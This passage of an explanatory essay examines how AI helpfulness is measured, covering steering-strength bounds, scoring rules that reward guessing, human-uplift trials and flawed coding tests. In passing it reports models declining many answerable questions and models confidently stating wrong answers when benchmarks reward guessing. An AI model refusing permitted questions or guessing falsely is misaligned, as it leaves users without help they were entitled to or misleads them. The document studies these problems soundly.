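- ε is the share of the wrong answers' probability that lies outside the T likeliest tokens (the theorem calls it a share of all probability, but the algebra in the proof requires this meaning);
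- α measures how evenly the wrong answers' probability divides between those that gain on the correct answer and those that lose to it, and is at most 0.5;
- β is the average gain or the average loss, whichever is smaller, in units of σ.

A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose the correct token has probability 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.1. For each unit of r, the noise happens to lower the first wrong token's logit by 0.5 relative to the correct one and to raise the second's by 0.5. The probability of a correct answer is then

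0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3 × exp(−0.5r) + 0.1 × exp(0.5r)).

This is 0.63 at r = 1, slightly better than without steering, because the stronger rival has become less likely relative to the correct answer. It falls to 0.54 at r = 3, 0.33 at r = 5 and 0.04 at r = 10. If steering keeps making a wrong answer more likely relative to the correct one, the wrong answer will eventually become the more likely of the two, however unlikely it was at the start.

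The proof replaces this denominator with something smaller and simpler, which can only make the fraction larger. It splits the wrong tokens into those that gain and those that lose, and treats each group as one token with the group's total probability and average change. This cannot increase the denominator, because an average of exponentials is never less than the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). The proof then gives both groups the probability of the smaller one, which introduces α. Finally, it replaces the sum of the two exponentials with 1 + x²/2, where x = λσβr.

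These steps make the bound quite loose. In the small case, it is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.125r²)), which gives 0.86 at r = 0 and 0.59 at r = 5, while the true values are 0.60 and 0.33.

### Why the bound cannot show that weak steering is safe

If the model answers a question correctly with probability 0.9, and α = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and λσβ = 0.4, then the factor in front of the last bracket is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045, and the bound is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.045 × (1 + 0.08r²)). The middle column below gives the bound's values, and the last column gives the values of a tighter version explained later.

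| Strength r | Published bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| 2.5 | 0.930 | 0.889 |
| 3.9 | 0.900 | 0.841 |
| 10 | 0.690 | 0.606 |

With no steering, the bound is 0.952, although the true probability is 0.9. At r = 2.5 the bound is still above 0.9, so it is consistent with steering having done no harm or even having helped. It drops below 0.9 only past r ≈ 3.9, and only then does it prove that steering has made the model less helpful. The crossing point depends on α, ε and λσβ, but not on P₀. It falls from about 4.7 to 2.4 as λσβ rises from 0.33 to 0.66, the range of values the researchers fitted to their data.

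The curve is an upper bound on helpfulness, so it doesn't limit how badly the steered model can perform. Wolf and colleagues read its flat start as a sign that small injections leave performance "relatively unharmed", but a model whose probability of a correct answer fell from 0.9 to 0.2 at r = 1 would also satisfy the bound. Showing that weak steering is safe would require a lower bound, which the paper doesn't give.

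The same problem affects the comparison between the two theorems. The alignment theorem gives the minimum gain in alignment from steering, and the helpfulness theorem gives the minimum eventual loss of helpfulness. These minimums don't show whether the actual gain is worth the actual loss.

Even the bound's quadratic shape comes from a step in the proof. For positive x, the exponential of x is at least 1 + x + x²/2, and the proof drops the middle term. Keeping it requires no new assumptions and gives the tighter bound in the table, which initially falls linearly instead of starting flat and drops below 0.9 at r ≈ 2.1.

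A better reason to expect a parabola applies to averages over many questions. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. Noise of one logit towards the correct answer raises this to 0.961, and one logit away from it lowers it to 0.768. The average is 0.864, a loss of 0.036. With half as much noise the loss is 0.009, a quarter as large. The loss is quadratic because the first-order gains and losses cancel in the average.

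The cancellation depends on the noise being as likely to help as to hurt, and whether the remaining effect is positive or negative depends on the question. If the correct answer starts at a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.9, the same noise of one logit in either direction raises its average probability to 0.337. Noise lowers the probability of a correct answer most on questions the model usually gets right, and can raise it slightly on those it usually gets wrong. A benchmark average therefore combines losses with some gains, so it may change less than the model's performance on the questions a user would trust it to answer.

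### Questions and answers outside the theorem

The theorem holds only with probability 1 − 2/T because its proof requires the noise to raise at least one wrong token's score more than the correct token's, and at least one wrong token's score less. The first condition fails if the noise raises the correct token's score the most, and the second fails if it raises it the least. Each failure has probability 1/T, since any of the T tokens is equally likely to come out highest or lowest. The bound therefore covers 80% of questions with ten tokens, and half with the four options of a multiple-choice test.

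Wolf and colleagues deal with the other half by averaging over all questions. As r grows, the token that the noise favours most ends up with nearly all the probability. With N possible answers, that token is the correct one on one question in N, so average helpfulness tends to 1/N, or 1/4 for four options. They describe such a model as guessing at random, but on any single question it would give the same answer almost every time, and only the choice of that answer would be random.

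The guarantee weakens as answers get longer. If the noise assumption holds at every token of an N-token answer, the paper's extended bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2N/T. With T = 10, this guarantee reaches zero at five tokens, and a program has far more. The paper's fallback is to use the bound for any single token, since a whole answer is never more probable than one of its tokens. But this limits the probability of one particular program, not the total probability of all the correct ones.

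### What happened to the Llama models

The claim that weak steering reduces helpfulness only slightly therefore depends on the experiments. Wolf and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 2 13B towards harmless and non-racist behaviour, and the chat version towards harmful and racist behaviour. Using the same vectors, they then tested the steered models on 100 MMLU questions per subject. They repeated the MMLU test on Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version, and the alignment test on the instruction-tuned version.

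For racism, they asked the model whether it agreed with each of 100 racist statements and took the difference between its rates of agreement and disagreement. For harmfulness, they recorded whether it complied with or refused each of 100 harmful instructions. In all four Llama 2 experiments, the expected score followed an S-shaped curve, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to change the score's sign.

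The harmfulness curve is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks. The researchers used greedy decoding for this curve, so the model either complies with a given instruction or refuses it, and it flips abruptly at some steering strength. They explain that the average curve is smooth because different instructions flip at different strengths. The curve therefore shows how these flipping points are spread, but little about how the probability changes on a single instruction.

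On MMLU, the probability of the correct answer was highest near r = 0, fell slowly at first on either side, and approached 1/4 at high strengths. The paper describes the loss at r = 2.5 as "still not too great". This supports moderate steering, because most of the measured ability remained at a strength that reversed the behaviour.

They also fitted the formulas to the data and compared the constants with direct measurements:

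| Constant | Fitted to the curves | Measured from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Δλ (alignment) | 0.5 to 3 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| λσβ (helpfulness) | 0.33 to 0.66 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

For the helpfulness constant, they measured how much steering changed the logits of the ten most likely tokens relative to the correct token's logit. The changes were approximately normally distributed, and their standard deviation grew in proportion to r, as the noise assumption requires. The standard deviation was about 0.5r for the chat model and 0.1r to 0.2r for the base model.

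The fitted and measured ranges of λσβ overlap only between 0.33 and 0.4, though the authors say the values agree. The formula squares this constant, so doubling it quadruples the predicted effect. The gap between fitted and measured values is wider for alignment, and restoring the missing ½ doubles the fitted values of Δλ to between 1 and 6. The authors attribute that gap to estimating Δλ directly over the whole range of steering strengths, while behaviour changes mostly within a narrow part of that range, where the separation grows faster.

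A fitted curve also can't test a bound, because its constant was chosen to make it run through the data. A bound with independently measured constants should lie above every data point. The fits show that the measured curves have roughly the predicted shape, which would also follow from many other explanations.

HumanEval is the only test with longer answers. The chat model's score again peaked at a steering strength near zero and fell in both directions, though not symmetrically. The authors say their bounds capture this asymmetry, but the strength appears in the helpfulness bound only as r², so for a given question the bound is the same for steering in either direction.

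### Other explanations for the same curves

A later paper, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026), also finds a tanh-shaped curve for the probability of the concept one steers towards, but without assuming random noise. It analyses a simplified model that has learned the next-token probabilities of its training data perfectly.

The researchers measure the damage by cross-entropy, the average of −ln P(next token) over ordinary text, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. Near zero strength, the increase in cross-entropy is proportional to the square of the strength. This is because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on its data, so a small push in any direction produces no first-order change. They confirmed on real language models that cross-entropy follows a U-shape around zero strength.

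This is a stronger reason to expect quadratic damage, but it concerns how well the model predicts text overall. The probability of a correct answer need not fall quadratically on any particular set of questions, because those questions are a tiny part of what the model learned to predict.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, under very strong steering, the steering vector dominates a transformer's activations, so the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt. Such a model would also score about 1/4 on a four-option test, even if it always chose A, as long as each letter is correct equally often. The fall towards 1/4 in the Llama experiments could therefore come from either random noise or a fixed preference for certain letters.

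In a third account, *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly steered models preferred a target concept and, separately, how probable coherent, on-task answers remained. At low steering strengths, the log-odds of the preference grew roughly linearly with strength, which is equivalent to the expected score following a tanh curve. The probability of on-task answers was highest near zero strength and fell as steering got stronger.

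They attribute the decline to activations leaving their normal region, where the later layers have learned to process them. Their formula fits the measurements very closely, but it has up to nine adjustable constants, so the close fit is only weak evidence for the formula.

If the damage is random noise, its size depends mainly on how strongly the model is steered, but if it comes from leaving the usual region, a vector that stays closer to that region could change behaviour just as much with less damage. Xu and colleagues trained vectors to preserve on-task answers as well as to shift the preference. These vectors outscored the others they tested, which suggests that at least some of the damage is avoidable.

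### Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* reported the best-known test on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which is now several generations behind current models. The researchers found their directions by dictionary learning, which searches a model's activations for a large set of directions, called features, that each respond to a recognisable topic. They chose 29 features related to social bias and politics, such as awareness of gender bias, political neutrality and opposition to abortion, and steered with each at nine strengths from −20 to 20.

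MMLU accuracy changed little at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that range. The researchers were surprised that the range was much the same for all 29 features. It was also similar on PubMedQA, a test about medical research. They call the range a "sweet spot" because steering within it could still change the model's answers on bias and politics considerably. These strengths are not comparable with those in the Llama experiments because the two studies scale their vectors differently.

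With ten samples per question, the estimates were noisy enough that the curves fluctuated visibly around zero. The researchers warn that they could have missed subtle effects, so "little loss" means little loss that this test could detect. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) describes the same pattern for several other steering methods, where MMLU scores changed little under weak steering and fell under strong steering. At low strengths, three of the methods slightly raised scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test.

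Some of Anthropic's results suggest that steering does more than add random noise to unrelated questions. Varying the steering strength between −5 and 5 changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6% for the feature for opposition to abortion, but by only 3.9% for a feature about immigrants taking jobs. Steering with the gender-bias feature raised a measure of age bias by 13%. These shifts look systematic, perhaps because the model's internal directions for these topics overlap. The results concern opinions and stereotypes, so steering could still act like noise on factual questions, but a user can't assume that a question is unaffected because its topic is different.

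The sample replies in Durmus's *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) show that steering can make a reply less helpful in ways that MMLU accuracy doesn't measure. The prompt asks the model to complete a sentence that begins "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offers six completions, some with "he" and some with "she". With the gender-bias feature set to 5, which is inside the sweet spot, it gives a single completion with "she" and adds a comment on women in nursing. At 12, it ignores the sentence and talks about men in elementary teaching. The reply at 5 is still coherent, but someone who wanted a few ideas for the sentence would find it less useful than the unsteered reply.

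Anthropic lists its reliance on multiple-choice tests as a limitation, because they "only capture narrow aspects of model performance in isolated scenarios". It suggests having people compare the steered models' answers instead. Wolf and colleagues expect their bound to remain meaningful where no correct answer exists. Neither study tested this, although later ones such as Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) score steered models on open-ended answers.

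## What does the definition miss when a correct answer exists?

Even when a question has an answer key, the probability of a correct answer leaves out two things that matter to users. It scores a wrong answer and "I don't know" both as 0, so a model loses nothing by guessing. It also measures only the model's own answers, and a model can answer a question correctly on its own while most people who consult it still get the question wrong.

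### Why guessing always pays

Suppose a correct answer earns one mark and anything else earns zero, and a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly. Its expected score is 0.4 if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Even with a 1% chance of being correct, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when only correct answers earn a mark, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Some answer must be correct, so at least one has a positive probability of being correct, and giving that one has a positive expected score.

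Multiple-choice tests strongly reward guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a blind guess on MMLU earns 0.25 marks on average. A model that admitted ignorance on 100 questions would therefore finish about 25 marks behind one that picked letters at random. HumanEval gives no credit for abstaining either.

Kalai and colleagues argue that this incentive partly explains why models hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. The researchers told DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

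Their explanation begins with pretraining, when a model learns to predict a large amount of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them in that text. A model that wrote only true statements could also tell true statements from false ones, because it would give the true ones higher probabilities. A model that can't tell them apart will therefore sometimes write false ones. In a simplified setting, they prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

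Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but developers choose between versions of a model partly by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used by prominent leaderboards, and nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a judge model grade replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so "I don't know" could score lower than an answer that is partly wrong.

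The proof establishes that the incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it causes, and developers don't always follow it. The paper's journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
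| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, although GPT-5-mini has lower accuracy. In the last row, GPT-5-mini was told that only correct answers counted, and its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 points while its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9. Most of its answers to the questions it had declined would therefore have been wrong, yet it was more helpful when it guessed if helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer.

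### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that the test should state a confidence threshold t in the prompt. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer is correct with probability p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

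Multiplying by 1 − t shows that this is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty therefore makes answering worthwhile exactly when the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Answering at p = 0.4 | Answering at p = 0.8 | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain scoring) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
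| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

A model with a 40% chance of being right should guess under plain scoring and abstain under the other three rules. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The journal version has 3.)

In the earlier algebra, scoring answers +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 did not change the ranking of models, because every answer was either right or wrong. Abstention adds a third outcome. With a penalty of L for each wrong answer, the expected score becomes P(correct) − L × P(wrong), and P(wrong) can no longer be calculated from P(correct) alone. The two models from the first section both answer 72% of questions correctly, but the one that never declines is wrong on 28% and the other on 3%. With a penalty of 1 they score 0.44 and 0.69, and with a penalty of 3 they score −0.12 and 0.63.

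Real models can differ this much too. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave matching descriptions for 38.8% of questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Gemma declined to answer far less often.

In the steering experiments, a vector that turned half of a model's wrong answers into admissions of ignorance would not change the model's probability of answering correctly, so it would not count as an improvement under the definition.

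### Telling the model the penalty

Most earlier benchmarks that penalized wrong answers did not state the penalty in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues object that a model then has to guess how confident it should be before answering, and that no single model can be best for every hidden confidence threshold unless it is always right. If the prompt states the threshold, one model can do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

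In February 2026 they tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer models. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% and correct ones from 49% to 42%. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. But accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

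Even without the safeguard, stating the marking scheme raised GPT-5's score under a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but were still overconfident.

The paper reports that when the rules are stated, the safeguard helps at every penalty, including zero. At zero, though, the paper replaces the safeguard with a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. That result therefore doesn't show that abstaining when answers disagree preserves accuracy, and it couldn't, because abstaining never earns a mark under plain scoring.

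### A benchmark that subtracts errors

Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models, publishes the best-known current scores of this kind. Its benchmark asks factual questions in business, law, health, software and other fields. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, criticises others for rewarding guesses. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, with no penalty for declining. This score runs from −100 to 100 and corresponds to L = 1, or a threshold of 50%.

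In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered. So when the leading model doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time.

The company reports that tendency separately as a hallucination rate, the share of incorrect answers among all responses that are not correct. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, at 8%. A low rate is a good sign in a model that also answers many questions correctly, but a useless model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

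The penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks first. In September, Artificial Analysis had Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy with 67%, but GPT-6 Astra led on net score by 44 to 43. A heavier penalty would have widened Astra's lead, because its higher net score and lower accuracy mean that it gave fewer wrong answers. In December, the same three settings of Fable 5.2 led on both measures. The December question set left out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the change of questions can't explain the rise in net score from 44 to 67.

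### Whose penalty?

With a penalty of 1, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this doesn't suit every case, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing a lift's maximum load. A user who can check an answer in seconds may want guesses at 20% confidence, while one who can't may want no answer below 99%.

For some comparisons, the exact penalty hardly matters. On the SimpleQA figures above, o4-mini has 4.6 points more correct answers than GPT-5-mini and 56.0 points more wrong ones, so GPT-5-mini scores higher for any penalty above 4.6/56.0, or 0.08 (a threshold of about 8%). A user should prefer o4-mini only if they want answers even when those answers are more than twelve times as likely to be wrong as right. In the September contest between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, however, the order changed somewhere between a penalty of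 0 and a penalty of 1, and reasonable users could well disagree about which penalty in that range is right.

Stating the threshold in the prompt makes the test fair but doesn't determine which threshold is right. The journal version acknowledges that people rarely attach one to a question. Someone who asks how many people a lift can carry expects the model to work out that a mistake would be serious. A benchmark with stated penalties measures whether a model can follow a given level of caution, but not whether it can choose the right level itself.

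Models can also be too cautious. *KGHaluBench* reports that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined almost half of its questions, and recommends that models at least suggest where to look when they decline. *Know2Guess* (2026) separates questions that a model should answer from questions where it should abstain. Qwen3-8B abstained on all the questions where it should have, but also on 36% of those it should have answered. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 92% and 6%. An overall abstention rate would not show how much better the newer model is at judging when to abstain.

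Grading every answer as correct, wrong or an abstention is still crude. If a model knows the season of someone's birthday but not the day, "sometime in autumn" is a useful reply, but a strict grader has to mark it as wrong or as an abstention. Kalai and colleagues accept this limit and leave out degrees of error for simplicity.

### Measuring the benefit to the user

A penalty improves the score given to the model's answer. It still doesn't show what the answer did for the person who asked, and for that an evaluator has to measure people:

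benefit = P(user is right with the model) − P(user is right without it).

A model that is always correct does not help users who already know the answer, and a model can leave people worse off if it draws them away from a better source. Researchers estimate a model's effect by randomly assigning people to work with or without it. They often call this effect "uplift", but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word because it implies an improvement that studies do not always find.

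The first term depends on more than the model's knowledge. Writing c for the probability that the model gives the right answer at some point in the conversation,

If the model answers correctly with probability c, then P(user is right with the model) = c × P(user is right, given that the model answers correctly) + (1 − c) × P(user is right, given that the model does not answer correctly).

A benchmark measures the model's answer to a complete, carefully worded question. But the value of c depends on what the user types, and the user must then recognise the right answer and act on it.

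### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case.

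The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a web search. Each participant judged up to two scenarios, choosing among five courses of action and naming the conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

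| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well as the people using models on the course of action, but clearly better at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. If about a third of the model users named a relevant condition, then about 47% of the control group did, so using a model lowered the rate by around 13 percentage points. For the course of action, the standard error of the difference between two groups of this size is almost 3 points, so the study could have missed a benefit of a few points.

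In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full scenario. Participants had often left out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the participant supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

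The loss after the model answered was at least as large. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but under 34.5% of final answers contained one, so participants named it after at most about half of those conversations. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of them relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, 39% of them relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the relevant suggestions.

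The models' accuracy on medical exam questions was largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models. Bean and colleagues measured this accuracy with 236 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, on the same conditions as their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. When a second model played the patient in place of the participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its scores showed no relationship with theirs.

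### Newer models, but not yet with patients

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now old. Better models might help people more, but the researchers note that newer models might only widen the gap between what a model can answer and what its user learns. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with current models and human participants.

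Two 2026 papers study parts of the problem without human participants. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* argues that most evaluations start from a case someone has already organized, although organizing the case is the doctor's job in a clinic. It cites a classic study of 80 new patients in which the diagnosis made after the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of them. It therefore tests whether models ask the key questions before they give advice.

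*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models on messages written in the style of patients. The models chose the right level of urgency in 66.1% of cases in a constrained exam format and in 72.0% when they could reply naturally. With minimal messages, the figures were 61.2% and 68.1%. An exam format can therefore understate how accurately a model would advise a patient, and even newer models are somewhat less accurate when messages are shorter. But the researchers who wrote these messages had all the relevant facts, while the trial's participants often didn't know which facts were relevant.

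### MMLU questions as conversations

The medical scenarios differ from the benchmarks in many ways at once. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a closer comparison by giving the same questions to models, to people, and to people working with models. The researchers took 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral judgement and recruited 650 online workers for the main study, paying them a bonus of $0.10 per correct answer. Participants answered some questions alone and others after chatting freely with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

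The result depends heavily on how one measures the model alone. When Chang and colleagues made the model answer with a single letter, its accuracy differed from its users' by 21 points on average. The difference was 10 points when they let it write freely and extracted its choice afterwards, so about half of the apparent gap between model and user came from the answer format.

When the models answered on their own in free text, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B. When people answered with a model's help, the difference was 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 if they first tried the question themselves. Someone using the first figure to choose between an expensive model and a cheap one would have overestimated the difference for users by a factor of three to five.

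People benefited overall. Among participants who first tried each question alone, 54% of those who were wrong became right after using the model, and 10% of those who were right became wrong. If these rates apply at every level of accuracy, the benefit to a group that starts with accuracy u is 0.54 × (1 − u) − 0.10 × u. A group that starts out right half the time would gain 22 percentage points, while one that starts out right 90% of the time would lose about 4.

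The model's accuracy on a question only weakly predicted how much it helped users with that question. The correlation was 0.26 or 0.27, depending on whether participants tried the question first. Some of this weakness is noise, because each question had few human answers, but noise alone can't explain the difference between the model's accuracy and its users' accuracy. The correlation between those two was about 0.45, and Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been at least 0.88 if they had differed only by chance.

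Most of the errors arose before the model replied. Some participants using GPT-4o got questions wrong that the model alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. In these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer only 36% of the time, no clear answer 43% of the time, and a wrong answer 21% of the time. In 69% of them, the participant's first real message was not a close rewording of the question, and often left out something essential, such as a number in a mathematics problem. Another copy of GPT-4o labelled the conversations, so these percentages are less certain than the accuracies.

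Users also sometimes correctly answered questions that their model almost never got right alone. In nearly half of these conversations, the model had given the right answer, so the user's way of asking had helped. In others, the user noticed the model's mistake.

### With the model, compared with what?

Chatbots helped people in *ChatBench* but not in the medical trial, probably partly because the two studies used different baselines. *ChatBench* compared the chatbot with a person working alone on an exam question. Bean and colleagues compared it with a person who could search the web, where good medical information is easy to find. The same model could show a large benefit in the first comparison and none in the second.

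Later designs are more explicit about this. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets up a comparison in which people reproduce the results of scientific papers with or without a coding agent that runs GPT-5.4. Those without it may read documentation and forums, but they must add "-ai" to every Google query to suppress the AI summaries that Google shows by default. The baseline is therefore web search without AI.

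## Is code that passes its tests helpful code?

On a coding benchmark, a program counts as correct if it passes a particular set of tests. A test typically runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one, so the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. If the tests are too weak, a faulty program can pass. They can also be so narrow that they reject a valid program. Even a program that works perfectly may be so awkwardly written that the project's maintainers would reject it.

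### How bad tests distort the score

Suppose a model writes a valid program with probability v, and the tests pass a share a of valid programs and a share f of faulty ones. The measured score is then

P(pass) = v × a + (1 − v) × f.

With v = 0.6, a = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the score is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. It is close to the true value of 0.60 only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. About one in eight of the passing programs is faulty, and a tenth of the valid programs fail.

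Bad tests also make changes in v look smaller than they are. If a and f stay the same, each one-point change in v changes the measured score by only a − f points, or 0.7 in this example. A steering vector that lowered the chance of a valid program by 10 points would lower the benchmark score by 7.

### Tests that are too weak

HumanEval has 9.6 tests per problem on average, and many problems have seven or fewer. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how much faulty code passes these tests. They had ChatGPT write about 30 difficult inputs for each problem, then generated many more by making small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. They ran the model's program and a reference solution on each input and compared the outputs. The expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, has 764 tests per problem on average.

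One of the problems is to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the common elements and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. Python often returns a small set of small numbers in ascending order, so the program passed all the original tests. It failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

The scores below come from one greedily decoded program per problem.

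| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

About one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that passed the original tests was faulty. Both open models beat ChatGPT on the new HumanEval+ tests, though neither had done so on the original tests. All four models are long obsolete, but researchers still use HumanEval+, as in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

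Adding tests helps only if the expected results are right. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, including ten logic errors. One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, lacked a pair of brackets and rejected 31 December 1999. None of the original tests exposed the mistake. Every correct program would have failed a test for that date generated from the faulty solution, so the researchers rewrote the reference solutions before using them.

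Knowledge benchmarks have the same fault in their answer keys. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, such as a wrong key or two correct options. Among the virology questions they checked, 57% had errors.

### Tests that are too narrow

HumanEval problems are short exercises. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real faults and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs an issue (a report from the project's users or developers) with the pull request that resolved it (a proposed change that the project's maintainers reviewed and merged). The model receives the issue and the old code, but not the tests. Its change must pass tests that the old code fails, without breaking tests that the old code passes.

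The tests usually come from the human developer's pull request and were written to check one particular change, so they may depend on details that another valid solution wouldn't share. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove problems with such tests. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Announcements of new models came to include scores on it as standard.

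In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- 35.5% had narrow tests, which demand a specific implementation;
- 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the problem description doesn't mention;
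- 5.1% had other faults.

In one problem from the pylint project, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A valid solution that names the function anything else fails. In a problem from the sympy project, the original pull request fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, but the description includes only one.

The 59.4% applies only to problems chosen because a strong model had trouble with them, so it can't be extended to all 500. It amounts to 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more among those OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. Its page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labelled "Flawed". If nobody could solve the 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about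 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

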